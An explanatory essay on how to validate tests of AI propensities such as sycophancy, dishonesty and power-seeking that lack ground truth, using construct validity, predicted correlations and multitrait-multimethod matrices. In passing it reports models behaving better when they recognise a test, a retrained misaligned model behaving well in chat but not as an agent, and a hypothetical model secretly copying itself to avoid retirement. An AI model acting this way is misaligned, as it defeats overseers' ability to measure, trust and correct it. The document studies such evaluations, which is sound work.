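# Validating tests of AI propensities without ground truth: correlations with other indicators as evidence

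## What propensity evaluations measure and why they lack a criterion

A propensity evaluation tests what an AI model tends to do, such as whether it flatters people, misleads them, treats some groups worse than others, or tries to gain control over its surroundings. Most of these tests target large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. An evaluator writes a set of prompts or staged tasks, collects the model's responses, and treats the share that show the behaviour as a measure of how strong the tendency is.

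The hard part of a propensity evaluation is interpreting the result. Suppose that two models take a 500-prompt test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Model A gives sycophantic answers to 12% of the prompts and model B to 30%. The gap is too large to be luck, at about seven times its standard error (the typical size of the random error in such a difference), so B is more sycophantic on this test. But nothing outside the test can settle whether B is also more sycophantic in ordinary use. Psychologists call an independent, trusted standard for checking a test a criterion. Melting ice can serve as one for a thermometer, because it is at 0 °C whatever the thermometer shows, but sycophancy has no comparable standard.

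People act on such scores anyway. Developers publish them in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from early 2024, lists scores for harmfulness, hallucination and bias in the GPT-4 card. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, commit to evaluating propensities and may include them in the risk tiers on which a release depends. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet duties under the EU's AI Act that the AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

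### Tendency and ability

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, count something as a model's capability if the model would usually succeed at it when it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. A model may be able to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refuse every time. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a more ordinary example. A system that assigns staff to tasks can find the best allocation, and does so when age and gender play no part, but a bias distorts its choices when they do.

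Scores seldom separate propensity from capability. Honesty is the tendency to state what one believes to be true, while truthfulness is the tendency to produce true statements. A model that learns more facts will become more truthful even if its honesty never changes. According to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, the "honesty" scores of its day mostly measured truthfulness, since the graders had no way of knowing what the model believed. Similarly, a sycophantic model has to work out what people want to hear, so a newer model's higher sycophancy score may partly reflect better guessing. Propensities also differ from capabilities in that too much or too little of a propensity can do damage, whereas more capability helps with a task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model propensity with a two-sided response curve.

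### An answer key and a scoring rule

Capability tests usually have an answer key, such as the correct sum for an arithmetic problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. Evaluators can take questions from existing exams or generate problems and solutions in bulk with a short script. There are no public exams in honesty, as *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* notes, and no script generates social situations paired with correct responses. A propensity test instead has a scoring rule that a human rater or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) uses to decide which responses count. A rule for sycophancy, for example, determines which responses are counted as sycophantic but cannot show that they really are.

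The contrast with capability tests is not sharp. Some propensity tests do have an answer key, as when a truthfulness test checks answers against a database of facts. And an answer key only establishes whether individual answers are correct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it will solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Capability testers still have an advantage, because one clean success is strong evidence that a model can do something, while one flattering answer shows almost nothing about how often the model flatters.

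How often is a claim about all the situations that a model will meet, most of which no tester has seen. A model's sycophancy in use is a weighted average: for each kind of situation, the share of use that it makes up, times the rate at which the model flatters there. A test has its own weights. The 12% and 30% could have arisen as follows, with invented figures, if essay feedback made up 80% of the test and 20% of real use:

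| | Rate in essay feedback | Rate in factual disputes | Score on the test | Rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 12% | 33% |
| Model B | 35% | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The order of the models reverses even though every number on the test is correct. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues consider this dependence on the mix of situations a weakness of current propensity scores. They also object that testers often elicit the tendency where nothing is at stake, and that the scores are confounded with capability or with a model's policy of refusing certain requests. An evaluator who knew how often each situation occurs in real use could reweight the results, but a new model has no record of use yet.

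The behaviours that worry people most are also rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of recording no instances, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred a day. Evaluators can raise the rate by staging situations that invite the behaviour, but they are then measuring the rate in staged situations rather than in ordinary use.

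Raters also disagree about which responses show a propensity such as sycophancy. Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan, and the model praises the idea for two paragraphs and mentions in the third that the costs do not add up. One rater marks this as flattery and another as tact, and nothing in the transcript makes either of them wrong. A stricter rule would make them agree, but their agreement would not show that the rule defines sycophancy correctly. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, and averaging over more prompts of the same kind does not remove this error.

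### How psychologists manage without a criterion

Psychologists who measure extraversion or anxiety have the same problem, and their vocabulary fits the AI case well. A construct is the unobserved attribute that the tester wants to measure, such as sycophancy. An indicator is any observable score or fact that the tester takes as a sign of the construct, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. A correlation measures how closely two indicators go together across a set of subjects (here, models) on a scale from −1 to 1. When it is near 1, models that score high on one indicator also score high on the other; when it is near −1, they score low on the other. A correlation of 0 means that the two indicators have no linear relationship.

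Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Testers estimate it by giving the test twice, or by splitting it in half, and correlating the results. A valid test must be reliable, but high reliability is only weak evidence of validity, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Salaudeen and colleagues take this definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. Under this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same score of 12% may be a valid measure of flattery in essay feedback but a poor measure of flattery in general.

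Testers have three classical ways to establish validity. Content validity requires the prompts to sample the whole range of situations in which sycophancy could appear. Experts can judge this by reading the prompts, provided they agree on what counts as sycophancy. For criterion validity, the tester correlates the scores with a trusted standard, measured at the same time or later, as an employer might compare aptitude test scores with job performance a year on. This method is mostly unavailable for propensities.

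To assess construct validity, a tester works out from the nature of the construct what the score should and should not correlate with, then checks whether the results match. A sycophancy score should rise and fall with other signs of sycophancy (convergent evidence) and be largely unrelated to, for example, the average length of a model's answers (discriminant evidence). Salaudeen and colleagues add two further forms of validity, one about whether results carry over to other settings and one about the consequences of using the test. They also stress that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

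### A correct label is not yet a tendency

An evaluator can check a judge model by asking people to label a sample of transcripts and counting how often their labels match the judge's. This check is worth doing because it shows whether the judge labelled those transcripts correctly, but it does not show whether the labels reflect a lasting tendency of the model being tested. In the table above, the conclusion about how the model behaves in use was wrong even though every label was right.

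A judge that makes errors can still rank models correctly. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If two models have true sycophancy rates of 12% and 30%, their measured rates will be 15.2% and 30.5%. The gap is slightly smaller, but the order is the same. Judge errors become serious when they differ between models, such as when the judge mistakes one model's warm tone for flattery.

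Inferring a tendency from a labelled answer is hardest when the test only describes a situation. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. The answer is easy to label, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are unlikely to represent what the same model does as an agent inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its commands. They point out that treating the answers as a measure of safety assumes both that responses to descriptions carry over to behaviour inside a scaffold and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They mainly argue against the first assumption.

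They illustrate the difference with a model that could copy itself to avoid retirement. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it has an opportunity to make a secret copy, and is asked whether it would do so. An agent would instead receive a stream of office chat about lunch, a fire-safety document, and a cheerful email from which it would have to infer that a replacement was coming, and nobody would ask it anything. It could act through long sequences of seemingly harmless steps and adjust to what happened along the way. The scaffold would prompt it to plan and would store its notes. The two cases therefore differ in their inputs, the available actions, the feedback, and the processing between input and action.

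Part of their evidence is that language models often change their answers after trivial rewordings of a prompt. If two descriptions of the same situation produce opposite answers about what the model would do, at least one answer is false. Comparisons of chat and agent behaviour provide more direct evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak prompt. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

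Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and the question open, which seems right. Some of the evidence concerns ability. Models answer more questions correctly when given tools, which shows that scaffolds matter but reveals little about inclination. The comparisons of chat with agents show differences in level. If every model misbehaved more as an agent but the models kept their order, a questionnaire would badly underestimate the danger and still rank the models correctly. Checking whether they keep their order requires giving both kinds of test to the same set of models and correlating the scores. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that good questionnaires may be valid for chat use. For agents they want tests in realistic environments with genuine opportunities to misbehave, but they think even the better existing tests of that type lack demonstrated construct validity.

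### Partial criteria

Records of what a model does with real users after release provide part of a criterion. The European Commission text commits signatories to this kind of monitoring, and its examples include user feedback and privacy-preserving logging. These records reflect how often different situations arise in real use. But they become available only after the decision to release, they cover only what users asked for, and someone still has to apply a scoring rule to them.

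There is less room for argument about what counts as an incident, and regulators pursue incidents. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it, and the number of incidents depends on how many people use a model and for what. A model may therefore have no recorded incidents because few people use it, rather than because it is safe.

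Researchers can also train a model to have the trait and see whether the test detects it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young start from the null hypothesis that the test fails to detect the propensity at all. Testers can reject this hypothesis if the test catches such models often enough across varied scaffolds and situations. This is the closest the field comes to a known reference point, because the training establishes the true answer independently of the test. However, it covers only implanted traits. A test may catch a model trained to flatter constantly but miss the milder flattery that ordinary training leaves behind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also concede that their procedure does not deal with models that hide a trait from testers.

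Since none of these standards covers the whole claim, a tester has to check whether test scores correlate with them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention in a footnote that a strong correlation between an assessment and other evidence for the same propensity would count in favour of the assessment's validity. How much it counts depends on which evidence the tester picks and on what else could explain the correlation.

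## State the claim and predict the correlations

A tester who computes enough correlations will find some that seem to support the test. Testers usually guard against this by predicting the correlations before gathering the data, a practice that goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation itself needs no defence, but if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and at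 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible. These last results count heavily against the critic, because a test of ambition should have correlated with vocational aim.

### A construct as a place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl hold that to say what something is means to state the laws in which it occurs. They call an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and they may connect constructs with observable facts, constructs with each other, or observable facts with each other. Some of the laws must involve observable facts, or nobody could check the network.

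A small network for sycophancy might contain four laws. Training on ratings from people who like agreement makes a model more sycophantic. More sycophantic models drop correct answers more often when a user objects. They are also less honest. Models that drop correct answers tend to overpraise weak essays. Any of these laws could turn out false, and a tester who gave one up would change what "sycophancy" means.

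People with different networks therefore mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The raters who disagreed about whether a response to a weak business plan was flattery or tact have the same problem, and no correlation will settle their dispute until they agree on a definition.

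### Writing the claim

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: the background concept (everything people loosely mean by a word), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the measurement instrument, and the individual measurements. It finds that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument without an explicit definition, which can produce a precise measure of the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measure constructs other than their stated targets.

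To decide how much evidence a claim needs, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether its object is something directly measurable or a construct, whether the test measured that same object, and, if not, whether the inference has to pass through a construct on the way. The sycophancy test from the previous section could support three claims:

- *Model B gives more sycophantic answers than model A to prompts like these.* The test measures this directly. The tester has to show that the prompts cover the relevant range and that the result carries over to the setting in question.
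- *Model B will drop correct answers more often in a tutoring app.* This is a different measurable quantity. A correlation between test scores and records from tutoring apps would support it, even if nobody could say what the test measures.
- *Model B is more sycophantic.* This is about a construct, so the tester needs convergent and discriminant evidence and a network to derive it from.

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a test that cannot support the third claim may still support one of the two narrower claims.

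A usable version of the third claim would be "Among current chat models, a higher score means a stronger tendency to distort or abandon an accurate judgement to please the user, both in feedback on work and in factual disputes." This version specifies the subjects, the behaviour, its purpose and the situations. Because it only compares models, the tester does not have to defend 12% as an absolute rate.

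### Predicting sign and size

The tester now lists indicators and writes down a predicted range for each correlation before computing any of them. The table below gives indicators and illustrative ranges for a study of 100 models, with each indicator measured on prompts that are not in the test.

| Indicator | Predicted correlation with the test | Reason | Counts against the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
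| How often the model drops a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason | 0.5 to 0.8 | A central case of sycophancy | Below 0.3 |
| Extra praise for an essay when the user claims to have written it | 0.4 to 0.7 | The same tendency in feedback | Below 0.2 |
| Flattery in real conversations, as rated by human readers | 0.3 to 0.6 | The same tendency in use, with noisy ratings | Below 0.1 |
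| How often the model corrects a false assumption in a question | −0.6 to −0.3 | Correction risks displeasing the user | Above 0 |
| How often the model drops a wrong answer when a user gives a sound argument | −0.2 to 0.2 | Openness to argument is not sycophancy | Above 0.4 |
| Average length of answers | −0.2 to 0.2 | Length is no part of the definition | Above 0.4 |
| Politeness in conversations with nothing to agree or disagree about | 0 to 0.3 | Some overlap in tone | As high as the first row |

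The politeness row could undermine this test the most. If the scores correlated as strongly with politeness as with dropping correct answers, the simplest explanation would be that the judge model mistakes a warm manner for flattery. The row about sound arguments is there to catch a different mistake, because a model that changes its mind whenever anybody pushes it would score high on many sycophancy tests, whether or not it is trying to please.

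To choose a range, the tester estimates how strongly the two attributes correlate and then allows for measurement error. In classical test theory, the expected correlation between two scores is the correlation between the attributes multiplied by the square root of the product of the scores' reliabilities. If the attributes correlate at 0.8 and the scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the scores should correlate at about 0.6. The range also needs an upper limit. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an intelligence test item should become easier with age, but that an item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect because it would measure little besides age.

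The number of models determines how much the table can rule out. With 100 models, a true correlation of zero will produce an observed correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. With 20 models, that interval widens to roughly −0.44 to 0.44, and several of the table's predictions would be very unlikely to fail.

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about dissimilar behaviours than to the same number about similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit all the dissimilar ones. If seven indicators all came from staged arguments scored by one judge model, successful predictions about them would provide little more evidence than a single one, because the shared method could make the indicators correlate.

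The sizes of the correlations also put rough limits on how much of the variation in scores the construct explains. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test, with creativity defined to exclude knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then creativity explains an estimated 36% or more of the reliable variation. This lower limit is tentative because the test and the problem may overlap in something other than creativity. Together, the two correlations suggest that creativity explains between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Cronbach and Meehl prefer such limits to a verdict that a test "is valid", and they doubt that a single coefficient can usually express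 construct validity.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose that the first row comes out at 0.1. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations, which call for different next steps:

1. *The test does not measure the construct.* The judge may be counting warm phrases. The tester can write a new test or rescore the old one.
2. *The theory is wrong.* Caving in to objections and overpraising essays may be separate tendencies that share a name. The tester can split the concept in two, as psychologists have distinguished types of anxiety.
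3. *The study did not test the prediction properly.* Perhaps nearly all the models held firm against objections, which left too little variation for a correlation to appear. The tester should run a better study.

The failed correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the tester has to consider how well other evidence supports each link. If the remaining rows came out as predicted, the objection prompts are more likely to be at fault than the test. If the theory has succeeded with many other tests, this test is most likely at fault.

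Testers can abuse this freedom, because they can always blame something other than the test when a prediction fails. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require any new scoring rule or revised theory to pass on fresh data, normally before publication. Otherwise the tester may only have fitted the theory to one sample. They are stricter with people who use tests than with people who develop them. A developer may bet that the test is right and revise the theory, but until the predictions hold, a user should treat scores only as suggestions for other evidence to confirm. By that standard, a company should not approve a model's release based on an unvalidated sycophancy score.

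### Outgrowing the first standard

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test can become better than the measure it was first checked against, so a score first checked against human ratings of flattery could become better than those ratings. Their main example is the thermometer. The idea of temperature arose because some things feel hotter than others, so the first thermometers had to agree roughly with touch. People then found that observers agreed closely when they read a thermometer, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that readings had an almost linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer reading because it disagreed with touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and consider it legitimate.

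Their other example is Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's schoolwork.

People could likewise come to trust a sycophancy test over human ratings. If its scores were more reliable than the ratings and better predicted both dropped answers and users' later complaints, it would be reasonable to trust the test when the two disagreed. But people came to trust the thermometer because its readings fit many precise regularities, and agreement with human ratings is only a first step toward that kind of evidence.

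### Nearly everything correlates

Meehl later attacked how psychologists tested such predictions. In *Sir Karl, Sir Ronald, and the Slow Progress of Soft Psychology* (1978), he argued that the null hypothesis, the assumption that two variables are unrelated, is almost always false. With enough subjects, nearly any two psychological variables will show a detectable correlation, a pattern known as Meehl's crud factor. With 10,000 subjects, a correlation of 0.05 is about five standard errors from zero, even though one variable accounts for only a quarter of 1% of the variation in the other. A researcher who predicts only the direction of a correlation would be right half the time by guessing.

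*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes ten influences that obscure correlational tests of weak theories. These influences usually have large effects that work in opposite directions, vary from study to study and are of unknown size. Counting the published studies that found the predicted correlation therefore reveals little about the theory.

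The objection is right about predictions that a correlation will merely be positive, but it does not defeat the procedure. In 1978 Meehl recommended predicting numerical values, even approximate ones, and the table does this loosely. If correlations were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a predicted range 0.3 wide would include the result by chance 15% of the time, compared with 50% for a prediction of the sign alone. Chance successes are more likely in practice, because correlations cluster around modest values. Because of the crud factor, testers should also predict a small range for an unrelated indicator rather than exactly zero, and a correlation clearly lower than those for indicators of the same construct.

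Studies of AI models rarely have thousands of subjects, so a trivial correlation will seldom be statistically significant. A worse problem may be that models differ in size, age and developer, and any of these differences could produce strong correlations between otherwise unrelated scores.

### Networks too vague to fail

A prediction tests a theory only if the theory could have implied something else. Critics of construct validation complain that psychological theories are too loose to be tested this way. Cronbach and Meehl largely concede this, writing that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that an incomplete network leaves the meaning of its constructs disturbingly loose.

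One of Cronbach and Meehl's own examples shows the danger of explaining correlations after the fact. Psychologists derived the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot somebody, professional actors, students who dropped out of high school, and nurses whose supervisors considered them unafraid of mental patients. A critic could say that a theory that fits both actors and careless hunters would fit anybody. Cronbach and Meehl reply that any clinician who knew the questionnaire could have guessed these results, so the theory was sketchy but had real content. That reply is convincing only where clinicians did make the guess beforehand.

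In practice the complaint is often fair. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have quantified validity with nomological networks as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. But testers can remove much of the vagueness by publishing the predicted ranges, and the results that would count against the test, before they collect data. Even a simple theory of sycophancy can imply that flattery should correlate more strongly with caving in than with answer length. Testers could still choose ranges so wide that no result would fall outside them, so readers should check the ranges as well as the results.

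### Whether correlation is what validity means

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They reject defining validity by correlations with other indicators, and want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

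Answer length could correlate with sycophancy without measuring it. Suppose the developers who train models on users' ratings also happen to train them to write at length. Length might then correlate at 0.7 with sycophancy across models, even though sycophancy doesn't cause the length. A developer could halve a model's "sycophancy score" by asking for shorter answers, and the model would flatter people as much as before.

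This is a strong objection to treating correlations as validity itself, but correlations can still be evidence of validity. If sycophancy varies between models and raises the scores on two tests, those scores should correlate unless some other influence cancels the effect. If they don't, that is evidence against the causal claim. Small correlations with politeness and length make some rival causes less likely. However, no set of correlations can establish the cause. A more direct test is to make a model more or less sycophantic and check whether its score changes.

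The two accounts are closer in practice than in theory. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score is not a reliable sign of weak mathematics. An evaluator can similarly read transcripts to see whether a model gave way because the user was annoyed or because the question was ambiguous.

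Whether the attribute exists is harder to settle. Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct, whereas Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to be real. Indicators can correlate without a single attribute causing them. In the network theory of mental disorders, which Borsboom also developed, a disorder arises from symptoms that affect one another. "Sycophancy" might likewise be a convenient name for several habits that reinforce each other.

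The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane take the other side and, like the professional testing standards, treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted. Messick treated all forms of validity as part of construct validity and included the social consequences of using a test. Kane treated validation as an argument in which the tester sets out the steps from score to conclusion and defends each one. For a sycophancy test, the steps might run from the labelled answers to the model's rate of sycophancy on prompts like those in the test, then to its rate in use, and then to a decision about release.

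Salaudeen and colleagues also tie validity to claims, but they keep the forms of validity separate because they think a test can be useful for prediction even when nobody agrees on what construct it measures. The causal definition is better for judging whether a score measures sycophancy at all, while Kane's approach is more useful for deciding what to do with the score. A test that measures sycophancy perfectly on essay prompts could still mislead a company that runs a medical helpline.

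### Practice in AI benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks do any of this. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, for concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were generous about what counted. For example, they accepted authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users wanted.

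Of the papers, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Such comparisons need not involve predicting a correlation in advance, so the share that followed Cronbach and Meehl's procedure is presumably far smaller. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a tester cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.3 differs from zero.

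These figures are only a rough guide to propensity tests. Alignment accounted for 8.1% of the benchmarks, and the review left out those that AI companies released without peer review. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. Bean and colleagues recommend comparing new benchmarks with existing ones and checking whether models' errors correlate with something other than the intended construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. Testers who want to do the same for propensities have to build much of the theory themselves because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, nobody has yet produced an explicit nomological network for AI constructs.

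## Measure each trait by several methods

A test score depends partly on the trait and partly on how the tester measured it. If a model scores as sycophantic on two questionnaires, it may just be agreeing with most statements it reads. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a trait paired with a method, and argue that testers cannot separate the effects of the two unless they vary both.

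A shared method can also make a false theory look right. Suppose a theory predicts that sycophancy goes with dishonesty but not with power-seeking. A tester measures sycophancy and dishonesty by questionnaire, and power-seeking by watching models carry out tasks. The correlations could match the prediction even if the three traits were unrelated, because only the sycophancy and dishonesty scores share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore want testers to have some confidence in each measure before testing a theory about how the traits relate.

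### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The tester measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. The resulting table has four kinds of entry:

- *Same trait, same method.* This is the reliability of a test.
- *Same trait, different methods.* An example is sycophancy by questionnaire with sycophancy by behavioural test. This is the convergent evidence.
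- *Different traits, same method.* An example is sycophancy by questionnaire with dishonesty by questionnaire.
- *Different traits, different methods.* An example is sycophancy by questionnaire with dishonesty by behavioural test.

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in the table. First, correlations between different methods' scores for the same trait should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, each of these correlations should be higher than either score's correlations with tests that share neither its trait nor its method. Published tests often fail this condition. Third, each should also be higher than either score's correlations with other traits measured by the same method. Most tests they looked at failed this condition. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. For example, if sycophancy is more strongly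 correlated with dishonesty than with power-seeking in questionnaires, the same should be true in behavioural tests.

One of their examples is a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey that measured courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" in schoolchildren, using peer ratings and a word-association test. Peer-rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test, but at 0.78 with peer-rated school drive, almost as high as its own reliability of 0.80. The word-association score for honesty even correlated slightly more with peer-rated poise (0.16) than with peer-rated honesty. A researcher with only the peer ratings would have seen reliable scores, strong correlations and no sign of a problem.

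Independent methods rarely agree closely, even on traits people can observe directly. In the best data Campbell and Fiske found, clinical psychology students rated themselves and three teammates they had lived with for six days. For four of the most valid traits, such as assertiveness, self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.31 to 0.46.

### Worked example

Suppose a tester measures sycophancy, dishonesty and power-seeking in a large number of models, using a questionnaire and a behavioural test for each. Every score has a standard deviation of 1 and is made up as follows:

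score = 0.6 × trait + 0.6 × method + error

The method term is whatever raises a model's scores on all tests of one kind, such as a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. The traits correlate at 0.2. The two methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Trait and method each account for 36% of the variance in a score, and random error accounts for the other 28%, so every test has a reliability of 0.72.

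To get the correlation between two scores, multiply their trait weights by the correlation between the traits, do the same for the methods, and add the results:

- Same trait, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0 = 0.36
- Different traits, same method: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.43
- Different traits, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0 = 0.07

The full matrix, with reliabilities in brackets, looks like this:

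| | Sycophancy (questionnaire) | Dishonesty (questionnaire) | Power-seeking (questionnaire) | Sycophancy (behaviour) | Dishonesty (behaviour) | Power-seeking (behaviour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy (questionnaire) | (0.72) | | | | | |
| Dishonesty (questionnaire) | 0.43 | (0.72) | | | | |
| Power-seeking (questionnaire) | 0.43 | 0.43 | (0.72) | | | |
| Sycophancy (behaviour) | **0.36** | 0.07 | 0.07 | (0.72) | | |
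| Dishonesty (behaviour) | 0.07 | **0.36** | 0.07 | 0.43 | (0.72) | |
| Power-seeking (behaviour) | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.36** | 0.43 | 0.43 | (0.72) |

The sycophancy questionnaire passes one comparison, because 0.36 is well above 0.07, so its scores contain something specific to sycophancy. It fails the other, because 0.36 is below 0.43. This means that a model's sycophancy score on the questionnaire predicts its dishonesty score on the questionnaire better than it predicts its sycophantic behaviour.

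An analyst who had only the questionnaires would see three reliable tests that all correlate at 0.43, with a single dimension accounting for 62% of the variance in the scores. The analyst would naturally but wrongly conclude that all three measure one general trait, perhaps "misalignment". Correcting for measurement error would make the mistake worse, because the correction removes random error but leaves the method effect in place. Dividing 0.43 by the reliability of 0.72 gives 0.60, three times the true correlation between the traits. A second analyst with only the behavioural tests would also find 0.43 and seem to have replicated the result. But if each analyst averaged the three scores into a measure of general misalignment, the two averages would correlate at only 0.27.

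### Separating trait from method statistically

In the worked example the weights were known. With real data, an analyst has to estimate them from the correlations. The standard factor model gives every score its own weights:

score for trait *t* by method *m* = *a* × trait *t* + *b* × method *m* + error

The analyst lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other, but assumes that traits don't correlate with methods. A computer then searches for the weights and correlations that best reproduce the matrix. If the *a* weights are larger than the *b* weights, the tests measure the traits more than the methods.

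*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this model a gold standard in concept but not in practice. Attempts to fit the model often produce no answer or an impossible one, such as a negative variance. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

The worked example shows why the model is fragile. With three traits and two methods, it has 22 unknowns but only 21 variances and covariances to estimate them from. A third method would provide more than enough, but if the weights were all about equal, different sets of values could still fit the data equally well. In the example, the correlations between tests take only three values: 0.36, 0.43 and 0.07. The weights of 0.6 reproduce them, but so does a combination of completely unrelated traits, methods that correlate at 0.17, trait weights of 0.54 and method weights of 0.66. Testing more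 AI models would not show which set of values is correct.

The gap between 0.36 and 0.07 is the same in both worlds. Campbell and Fiske similarly write that testers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning variance specific to a trait beyond what the methods share.

Analysts often simplify the model by forcing the methods to be uncorrelated, leaving out one method factor, or letting the errors of same-method tests correlate without including a method factor. According to Marsh and colleagues, these versions are more stable but restrict the form method effects can take, and experts disagree about which is best. Marsh and colleagues propose estimating each pairing of trait and method from several items, which removes random error, and then running significance tests on the comparisons that Campbell and Fiske made by eye.

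They demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people. With only 25 models, a correlation of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.18, so even its difference from 0.07 is uncertain for a single pair of tests. A study that small can probably support no more than a simple comparison of average correlations, with realistic error bars.

### What counts as a different method for a language model

Campbell and Fiske see reliability and validity as regions on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Where full independence is impossible, they advise testers to vary the source of the data, the situation, the people who observe and the scoring procedure. For language models the options include:

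| Method | What the tester records | What could still distort it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | How far the model agrees with statements about itself | A habit of agreeing, or a self-description learned in training |
| Multiple choice | The option the model picks in a described situation | A preference for certain positions, or one option that is obviously the approved one |
| Multi-turn conversation | What the model does as a simulated user presses it | The style of whatever model plays the user |
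| Agentic task | What the model does with tools and files | Ability at the task, or an artificial set-up |
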